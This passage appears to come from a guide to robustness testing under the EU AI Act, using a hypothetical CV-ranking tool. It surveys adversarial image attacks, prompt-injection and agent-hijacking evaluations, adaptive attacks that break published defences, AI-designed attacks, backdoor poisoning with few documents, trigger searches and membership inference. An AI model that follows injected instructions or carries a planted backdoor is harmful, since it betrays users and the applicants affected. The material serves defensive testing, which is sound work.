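A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values. If each value can move up or down by as many as 8 levels, it has 17 possible settings, and there are 17 to the power of 3,072 allowed pictures. Testers cannot check them all, so they search for one that makes the system fail.

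Most searches use the gradient. For every brightness value in the picture, the gradient gives the effect of a small change on the model's error, and a computer with access to the model can calculate all of these effects at once. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe projected gradient descent (PGD) as the most popular way to test robustness. With a limit on each brightness value, it repeats this step:

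x_new = P( x + η · sign(∇L(x)) )

Here x is the current picture, L is the model's error, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every value moves up or down by the same amount. The projection P pulls back any value that has passed the limit.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 8 levels is about 0.031. A value that starts at 0.500 and rises by 0.010 at each step reaches 0.530 after three steps. The fourth step would take it to 0.540, past the limit, so the projection returns it to 0.531. The other values move in the same way, and together these small changes can change the label the model assigns.

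The search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. Croce and Hein tested one published defence whose model was so confident in its answers that the gradient was zero for almost every value in the picture, which left PGD with no direction to follow. When they divided the model's internal scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, the same attack gave a much more accurate assessment. A provider that ran only the first test could have unknowingly reported a misleadingly good result.

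To make such mistakes less likely, Croce and Hein built a standard suite called AutoAttack. It combines four attacks:

- two improved versions of PGD, which adjust their own step size
- FAB, a further attack that uses access to the model
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only submits pictures and observes the output

The suite has no settings for the tester to tune, so it is harder to weaken by accident or on purpose. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower.

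Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defended models and listed both the AutoAttack result and the best known figure for each. An attack designed for a particular model can still outperform AutoAttack. For the mole app, AutoAttack would be an easy first check. If it beat the provider's own attack by a wide margin, the provider would know that its attack was weak.

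### Upper and lower bounds

The 340 altered photographs prove that the app can fail on those cases. A better search might also find harmful changes to some of the 600 photographs on which the attack failed. If a stronger attack fooled the app on 150 of those, the measured robust accuracy would drop from 60% to 45%. It could never rise above 60%, because the 340 altered photographs would still fool the app. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

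Certification gives a lower bound by proving mathematically that no change within a certain limit can alter the model's answer for a given input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to obtain such a proof for large image classifiers. With this method, the app would make many copies of a photograph and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Its model would label every copy, and the app would return the most common label.

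If the model gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies, no change smaller than the radius R can alter the app's answer:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

Any change to the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues considered every model that gives the winning label to 99% of the original cloud, and worked out which one would give it to the fewest copies after the shift. Even this worst-case model still gives the winning label to about 63% of the copies after a shift of 1.0. Its share falls to 50% at 1.16, and beyond that the majority label can change. The proof uses no information about the model except p, so it works for networks of any size.

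The app cannot calculate p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, with at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for an ordinary prediction from 100 copies.

The radius measures the total change to the picture, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every brightness value. A radius of 1.0 is enough to turn one value from black to white, or to change 1,000 values by 8 levels each. The app's attack test allowed every value to change by 8 levels, which adds up to a distance of about 12 in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A certificate with a radius of 1.16 therefore covers only a small part of the changes allowed in that test. The two bounds enclose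 the true robust accuracy only if both refer to the same system and the same limit.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy. The best ImageNet model for a radius of 0.5 had 49% certified accuracy and 67% ordinary accuracy. For a radius of 3.0, which required more noise, the figures were 12% and 44%. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), some researchers later extended the method to other shapes of allowed change, and others proved negative results about it.

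A certificate is strong evidence of robustness to small pixel changes, and no attack test can replace it. But it gives no guarantee against a patient who draws on the mole with a pen, because the drawing can change the image by far more than the certified radius.

### Why text is different

An applicant writes the whole CV, so the provider of the CV tool cannot assume that an attacker will make only small changes. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how much the meaning changes, since deleting the word "not" reverses a sentence, while an applicant can rewrite a whole paragraph and still say the same thing. Testing robust accuracy under "every allowed change" would have to cover almost any document a person could upload.

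Testers of language-model systems therefore limit the attacker's control, knowledge and resources, and report the attack success rate within those limits. For the CV tool, one threat model might describe an applicant who uploads a single file, has read the job advertisement and some advice online, can apply under three email addresses, and sees only an invitation or a rejection. Another might describe a business that sells "optimised" CVs and has a trial employer account, so it can upload hundreds of versions and see how the tool ranks each one. The 1.2% success rate from the provider's earlier test could be realistic for the applicant but far too low for the business.

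The provider can score these attacks fairly easily, because a program can check whether a CV reached the top five. The provider should also rank each CV without the hidden instruction, several times if the model's scores vary, so that it doesn't mistake chance for a successful attack.

### The US agent-hijacking evaluation

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It reports prompt injection tests on AI agents that measured how much the strength of the attack matters. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time.

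CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings in which an agent works with tools such as email or online banking. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across data that contains instructions for a harmful task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute on new attacks for this particular model. They used one random set of user tasks to develop the attacks and a separate set to test them, so that the attacks were not fitted to the test cases. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they were not designed for.

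The model was the same in both measurements. A provider that had stopped after the first would have had a properly documented success rate of 11%, but would have badly underestimated what a capable attacker could do.

CAISI also tested repeated attacks. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work later. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success on every task, 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The 80% average means some tasks were much harder to trigger than others.

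The average also hides differences in harm. One task was to send an innocuous email, while another was to send a victim's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately. For the CV tool, results should be reported separately for an attack that moves a candidate up three places and one that reveals other applicants' CVs.

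Repetition has a similar effect on more recent models. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card (a published account of a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A supplier's figure for one use of a model may therefore be a poor guide to another use.

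The provider partly controls how many attempts an attacker gets. If each upload to the CV tool had an independent 1.2% chance of success, an applicant with 25 attempts would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting repeat applications would reduce this risk without changing the model.

### Published defences and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

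The researchers used four general methods: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, automated trial and error guided by a language model, and a human red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to work. They generally kept the tests from the original papers, so the rates for different defences are not directly comparable.

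| Type of defence | Examples | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that filters suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check unknown to the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the defence |

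The standard attacks in AgentDojo, which do not adapt, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A provider could easily have bought or copied one of these defences based on those figures.

Human testers were more effective than the automated methods. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The researchers also found that models used as judges can make mistakes or be manipulated by attacks themselves, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

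Article 15 requires an appropriate level of security, so a provider can reasonably give more weight to the attackers it expects. An ordinary job applicant has neither the large computing resources that the researchers assumed nor the patience for such an attack. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But applicants can copy an attack that few of them could have invented. One skilled person can find a wording that works and post it online for thousands to use, so the test has to cover the most capable person who is likely to publish an attack.

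An adaptive test of the CV tool would begin with the filter that removes invisible text. The tester should know exactly how the filter works and try to get an instruction past it. If the provider has tested only the white text that the filter was built to remove, the 1.2% result shows little more than that the filter works on such text.

Even if a strong adaptive attack fails, that does not prove that a system is secure. The researchers write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". For a system without certification, the persuasiveness of a test report therefore depends on how hard the testers tried to break the system.

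### Red-teaming competitions and the 2026 models

Few small companies can employ a permanent red team, but public competitions now produce a lot of data about the models their products use. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with support from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

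In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action, which a program usually checked, and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. In one scenario, an email assistant marked a message about a critical deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

Every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than those in the earlier studies, partly because they count every attempt made while developing an attack. Participants made 271,588 attempts, asked for a formal judgement on 67,634 of them, and had 8,648 successes. The overall rate is therefore 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of formal submissions. Even at the lowest rate of 0.5%, a model that faced an equal share of the attempts, about 21,000, would have failed about 100 times. The number of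 successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants had not run out of weaknesses to find.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to a single message, because participants saw more of the agent's conversation than most real attackers would. This is only roughly true, since a more skilled group with the same knowledge might have found more attacks. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results.

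CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that succeeded against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the reverse. If the provider of the CV tool uses an older or cheaper model, attackers may be able to reuse methods developed against more robust ones. Security did not reliably increase with general capability, so the provider can also use the comparison of models' robustness when it chooses a supplier.

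Later models have done better. Anthropic's June 2026 system card reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. According to a consultancy's reading of the card (Digital Applied, 2026), adaptive attacks in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario.

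*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. It counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. The study concerns jailbreaks, so its success rates do not apply to hidden text in a CV. But it suggests that almost any product built on a current model would look secure if tested only against a list of old attacks.

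### AI attackers and ageing test results

AI can now do part of the red team's work. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 a library of more than 30 published attack methods and asked them to invent better ones. Without human help, the agents repeatedly wrote a new method, tested it within a fixed computing budget and studied the result. The researchers then tested the new methods on cases the agents had not seen.

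The best existing method succeeded 48% of the time against a safety filter from OpenAI, and the best new one succeeded 80% of the time. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 82% to 100%, although the agent had developed the method on other models. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known ideas, and agents without the library did much worse. These attacks required full access to the target model, so they threaten a CV tool built on an openly published model more directly than one that uses a closed model through a supplier.

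Defences built by other people can be harder to break. *Claudini* cites an earlier benchmark of 75 defences for image classifiers, in which the best AI agents broke 21% of real research defences and 75% of simpler exercises. Agents have improved quickly since then, so the 21% figure should give a provider little assurance.

There is little direct evidence on how long a test result stays valid. A good study would repeat tests on one unchanged system for several years, with the best attackers available each time. The closest example is SecAlign, a defence published in July 2025 with a report that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. By October, Nasr and colleagues had raised the attack success rate to 96% in the same kind of test, using an automated search guided by a language model. The weakness had probably been there from the start, but the original figure was useful to a buyer for about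 three months at most.

Gray Swan's schedule also suggests that test results quickly become outdated. In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues planned to update their benchmark every quarter because fixed tests soon become obsolete. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition in April, June, July and August. Commercial demand may explain some of those rounds, but developers would have less reason to take part if last quarter's results were still enough.

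The maker of the CV tool therefore cannot rely on rerunning its stored attacks. *Claudini* argues that AI-designed attacks should become the minimum standard for testing a defence. That is demanding for a company of ten people, but the cost is falling, and attackers can use the same agents. A sensible compromise would be to run automated adaptive attacks every quarter and hire human testers before each major release. Each report should name the attacking model and its budget, so that later readers can judge how much attackers have improved since.

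### The EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026, responds to the same development. It warns that AI makes attacks more automated and sophisticated, and that criminals will gain access to stronger capabilities as open-source models catch up. It also cites UK AI Security Institute research that found the length of cybersecurity tasks AI models can complete without help has been doubling over months rather than years.

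Three of its measures concern testing and access to strong models:

- An EU evaluation capacity for AI models, planned for 2027, will assess general-purpose models and the measures their developers take against systemic risks.
- A secure testing platform, due in the last quarter of 2026, will let organisations try out AI for defensive work such as finding vulnerabilities. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre are to run it.
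- A "European Blueprint", due in the same quarter, will set out how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities.

None of these will certify the CV tool. The European Commission states that the evaluation capacity will not be a conformity assessment body, and that the platform is not for checking general-purpose models against the AI Act. The Commission's short summary, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the platform as a service for critical sectors such as energy, health and finance, so a company whose software ranks job applicants is unlikely to get priority.

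The blueprint could still help such a company indirectly. Developers restrict access to some of the models that are best at finding weaknesses, so an honest tester may have to use a weaker model than a well-resourced attacker does. The blueprint is meant to cover cybersecurity firms as well as public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure. If a security firm obtained access through the blueprint, and the developer's terms allowed it, the maker of the CV tool could hire that firm to attack the tool with a stronger model than the maker could obtain itself. But the blueprint will not create new obligations for developers, so they will still decide who gets access.

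## Testing for poisoning, data leaks and model flaws

Testing the finished CV tool with altered files covers only one of the five weaknesses listed in Article 15(5). Data poisoning and model poisoning happen before the tool is finished. A confidentiality attack can succeed even if the tool ranks every CV correctly, and model flaws can arise without an attack.

### How a planted trigger works

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Training strengthens any pattern that predicts the outcome. An attacker can exploit this by adding invented hiring records to the training data that all contain the same obscure phrase and all end in a job offer. No genuine record contains the phrase, so nothing in the data contradicts the pattern. The finished tool ranks ordinary CVs as well as it would have without the invented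 records, but gives a high score to any CV with the phrase.

The provider's usual accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor. If none of the 1,000 test applications contains the phrase, the tool's output matches the recruiters' judgment on about 900 of them whether or not the backdoor is present.

### The 250-document study

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous number of documents, so size seemed to offer some protection. In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues), a study from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, challenged this assumption. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that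 training adjusts).

The amount of training text was proportional to model size, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

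The researchers gave each model 300 text openings with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the text it wrote. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

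The experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, are especially relevant to the provider of the CV tool because it fine-tunes a model on its hiring records. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an open model from Meta to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Whether the attack succeeded depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The provider therefore cannot rely on a rule that at most 0.1% of its records may be false, since that would allow 500 poisoned records in a collection of 500,000.

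In the main experiment, the researchers tested a behaviour that is easy to learn and notice, in models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen documents into the training data, rather than writing enough of them.

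In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful backdoor, which made an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They poisoned the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. This later training did not remove the backdoor, and larger models were more vulnerable. In the strongest setting, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts.

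This attack needed far more than 250 documents. The poisoned share was 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a different type of trigger, the success rate was 1.4%. The 250-document figure therefore applies to one simple behaviour, and a provider should not use it as a general safety limit.

Larger models may not be more vulnerable to every kind of poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poison placed in public online discussions. The poison made models favour one name over another without any trigger. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models of around a billion parameters kept less than 15%. Clean training may overwrite a general preference more easily than a response to a rare trigger.

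### Tests that a provider can run for poisoning

Provenance checks establish where data and models came from and who could have changed them. If the provider downloads its language model, it can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the whole file, and compare it with the one the supplier publishes. A mismatch means the file has changed, but the check cannot show whether the supplier trained the model on clean data. For its own hiring records, the provider can log the source of each batch and test the access controls by trying to edit records through accounts that should not have permission.

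The provider can also test its defences with planted samples. An engineer might write 200 false hiring records, keep a separate list of them and send them through the normal intake process. If filters and reviewers stop 170, 15% get through. The engineer then trains test copies of the tool with 0, 50, 100 and 250 planted records and measures how often the trigger lifts a low-ranked CV into the top five.

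If the trigger starts to work reliably at 100 records, an attacker would have to submit about 670 to get that many through the filters. Filters that let through only 1% would raise the number to 10,000, which somebody is much more likely to notice. The engineer must keep the planted records and the test copies out of the product.

This test covers only the kinds of poison that the engineer thought of. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose generally worked better than imitation conversations and had fewer features for filters to recognise. The planted set should therefore include records that look normal.

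Comparing a model with a clean reference model is most practical where the provider controls the training. The provider can train several copies of the CV tool on all its records, and several more on only the records from its most trusted sources. It needs several of each because training runs also differ by chance. If only the copies trained on all the records favour an obscure certificate, the provider knows to inspect the records from its less trusted sources.

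General quality scores are not sensitive enough for this comparison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same design, trained on the same amount of text with the same schedule. Quality on clean text fell as the share of poison grew, but they used larger shares than studies of backdoors do. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean models on general benchmarks.

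### Searching for an unknown trigger

A provider rarely has a clean twin of its supplier's model, so it may have to search the model itself. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on this problem called TrojAI. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main methods:

- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast, but works best on small models and with a set of reference models for comparison.
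- **Trigger inversion** works backwards from an unwanted output to an input that reliably causes it. It was arguably the programme's most successful method, but it needs much more computing power.

Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because there are so many possible inputs. If a model recognises 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about four years. Practical searches therefore rely on clues in the model, which an attacker can try to hide.

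*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a parameter search that found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models. When the attacker adapted to the search, it found no part of the trigger in any of 16 models. In the eight models where the attacker used simple noise as cover, the backdoor still worked every time.

Testers can also let the model write freely and hope that it reveals its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 outputs from a model with a known backdoor, and only one was related to the backdoor. A comparison between models ranked that output second among the 512, which could help a tester decide where to look. But the output would not have activated the backdoor, so the tester would still have had to find the trigger.

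Backdoors from a model's initial training may be even harder to detect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that they can operate through the same internal components the model uses for normal processing. If so, a search for abnormal internal activity could miss them.

A provider can estimate how much a clean search result should reassure it by planting backdoors in copies of its own model and counting how many the search finds. Suppose the search finds 18 of 20, with no false alarms, and the provider put the chance of a backdoor in the supplier's model at 1% before the search. If the search would also find 90% of real backdoors, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If a careful attacker has reduced the detection rate to 10%, the chance falls only to 0.9%. The provider does not know which detection rate applies, and an attacker can test a backdoor against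 published search methods before releasing the model.

A successful search is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If the tester finds a meaningless phrase that lifts almost any CV to the top, the tool has a serious problem, whatever the cause. Replacing the model is then safer than repairing it, because Reese and colleagues found that nobody can yet be certain they have completely removed a backdoor.

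### The weight of process evidence

An attacker needs access to a model's training data or components to poison it, whatever trigger they choose. Strict control over who can add data or replace components so protects even against triggers that no tester would think of, while a search can find only the triggers it was designed to detect. Records about data and suppliers therefore matter more for poisoning than for hidden text in a CV, where an engineer can attack the tool directly and see the result.

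*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions for developers of hiring systems: how they detect unusual patterns in incoming data, whether they could use their logs to investigate a poisoning incident, and what contractual safeguards they have from suppliers of general-purpose models. A provider should answer with evidence, such as the access log for its hiring records and the results of its planted-sample test. Records alone are unlikely to be enough, because Clause 11 of the draft standard prEN 18282 has a heading for poisoning resistance testing.

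Process evidence is weaker for the supplier's model. A company that trained on billions of web pages cannot vouch for every author and could easily overlook 250 poisoned documents. The provider can still ask the supplier for a description of its sources and filters, and for the results of any planted-sample tests it ran. The provider should also limit the damage a backdoor could do. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run, because the harmful action has to appear then, whatever triggered it.

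### Four ways to extract information

Confidentiality attacks differ in what the attacker learns. The distinctions between the first three attacks in this table follow *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021).

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Possible test of the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data | Mix CVs from the training data with similar ones from outside it, and try to tell them apart |
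| Model inversion | Typical features of a group in the training data | Use the scores to reconstruct a typical successful candidate, and compare the result with the real records |
| Training-data extraction | The contents of individual records | Train a test copy on invented CVs with unique details, and try to make it reproduce them |
| Model extraction | A working copy of the model | Train a copy on the tool's scores, and measure how often the two agree on new CVs |

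Model inversion is most dangerous when the group is small. In face recognition, each group may contain photographs of only one person, so its typical features can form a recognisable portrait.

Model extraction matters under Article 15 mainly if the copied model helps someone attack the original. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise read the article as concerned with how a system behaves under interference, rather than with theft or copying of the model. To test whether a copy helps attackers, the engineer can develop hidden instructions on it, with unlimited attempts, and then try the best ones on the real tool. If the attack success rate rises from 1.2% to 15%, the copy gives attackers a real advantage. Repeating the test with copies based on 1,000 and 10,000 queries would show whether a cap on queries helps.

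Membership inference can reveal sensitive information even though the attacker already has the record, because its presence in the training data can be sensitive. For example, if an employer learns that the CV tool was trained on an employee's CV, it knows that the employee has applied for a job elsewhere.

These attacks work because a model usually makes smaller errors on examples it has trained on. The simplest version treats every record with a small error as a member of the training data. Carlini and colleagues developed a stronger one, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which accounts for some records being easy for any model. The attacker trains many "shadow models", some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles more.

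### Why the false-positive rate matters

The true-positive rate is the share of members an attack correctly identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. Average accuracy can hide the difference between a useless attack and a dangerous one, as Carlini and colleagues show with two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but Attack A exposes 100 people in every 100,000, while Attack B exposes nobody with any confidence.

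The same problem appeared in a real test on an image classifier. The simple attack, which guesses that an example was in the training data when the model's error on it is small, was right about 60% of the time, but it identified no training examples at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

An attacker targeting the CV tool might have a list of 1,010,000 job seekers, 10,000 of whom have CVs in the training data. An attack with a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 2,000 people correctly and 50,000 wrongly, so fewer than 4% of those flagged would be in the training data. An attack with a true-positive rate of only 5% but a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 500 correctly and 1,000 wrongly. It would be much more useful to the attacker because one in three of the people flagged would be in the training data.

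A provider should therefore report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower. This requires a test with many non-members. A rate of 0.1% means ten people wrongly identified as members out of 10,000, but only one out of 1,000, so in the smaller test a single unusual CV could change the result.

### The limit from differential privacy

Differential privacy mathematically limits membership inference. The usual method restricts each record's influence on training and adds random noise, so that including or omitting any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

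An attacker's verdict of "member" is one such result. Its probability is the true-positive rate if the record was in the training data, and the false-positive rate if it was not. Therefore:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

For ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72. If δ is close to zero and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most about 0.27%. In the example with 10,000 members, the attacker would on average correctly identify at most 27 members and wrongly identify 1,000 non-members as members.

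The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. For ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the formula gives a maximum of 298%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. A provider that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε therefore tells customers very little. The limit also depends on the unit of protection. If ε = 1 applies to each CV and one person has three CVs in the data, the factor for that person can reach e³, which raises the limit from 0.27% to about 2%.

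An attack can also show whether the provider implemented the method correctly. If ε is supposed to be 1 and a large test repeatedly identifies 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there is an error in the training code or the privacy calculation.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a privacy budget of ε ≤ 1 as meaningful, but notes that differential privacy takes much more computing power and makes models less accurate. For the CV tool, lower accuracy could mean more unfair rankings, so the provider would have to weigh that risk against the risk to applicants' privacy. Differential privacy protects individual records but not facts about whole groups, and it does not stop someone from copying the model.

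### Membership inference on language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that membership inference works on large language models, but usually not well. They mostly measured it with the AUC, the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to run LiRA on models with up to 1 billion parameters. Under typical training conditions, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. Repeating training data made the attack stronger. For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

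*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on models with public training data and 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68, and carefully selected maths problems were much easier to detect than other data.

These averages are reassuring about the supplier's model, but a small group of people could still be badly exposed, like the victims of Attack A. The averages are also weaker evidence about the provider's own fine-tuning, where the model may read a fairly small collection of CVs several times. However, Jebreel and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained model and using standard methods against overfitting weakened LiRA considerably. They tested models trained on images and shopping records, not language models, so the provider needs to test its own tool.

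The choice of CVs for the comparison can easily make such a test unreliable. If the members are from 2024 and the non-members from 2026, an attack may only detect the date. Shi and colleagues found that mismatches between the two groups could shift the AUC by up to 0.42. To check for mismatches, they trained a simple classifier on the texts alone, without access to the model. On their matched data it scored 0.50, no better than chance. The provider's CVs should pass the same check.

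Jebreel and colleagues found that the records LiRA flagged at very low false-positive rates varied greatly between training runs, so deleting the flagged CVs and retraining may expose others. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership inference and training-data extraction, so a provider that gets a good result on one still needs to test the other.

### Model flaws without an attacker

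The term "model flaws" is undefined, but *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* gives "inherent design vulnerabilities" as an example. Reese and colleagues describe a more concrete candidate from research on backdoors, "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data and that work much like planted triggers. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow.

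The CV tool could learn a similar shortcut if one employer hired many graduates of a particular course for reasons unrelated to its quality. Applicants who discovered this could move up the list by mentioning the course, even though nobody had tampered with the data.

To test for such flaws, an engineer can take 500 low-ranked CVs, add the same irrelevant detail to each and count how many reach the top five. The engineer repeats the test with hobbies, unusual symbols, file properties and extra pages, then uses trigger inversion to look for additions that raise rankings more. Recruiters have to decide which details are irrelevant, because a real qualification should improve a candidate's position. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point about backdoor searches, which must exclude words naturally associated with the output in question.

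Such searches can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. *Patronus* (2025) reports unintended triggers in several models with backdoors. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), most of the triggers found were garbled text with little or no relation to the planted ones, yet they worked almost as well.

Finding a phrase this way does not show whether an attacker planted it. The provider must fix the weakness either way, but what else it must do depends on the origin. If the tool learned a shortcut from genuine records, more balanced training data may be enough. If somebody inserted false records, the same data may contain other triggers, and the provider will need its access logs to see which records that person could have changed.

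## Regression testing after a change

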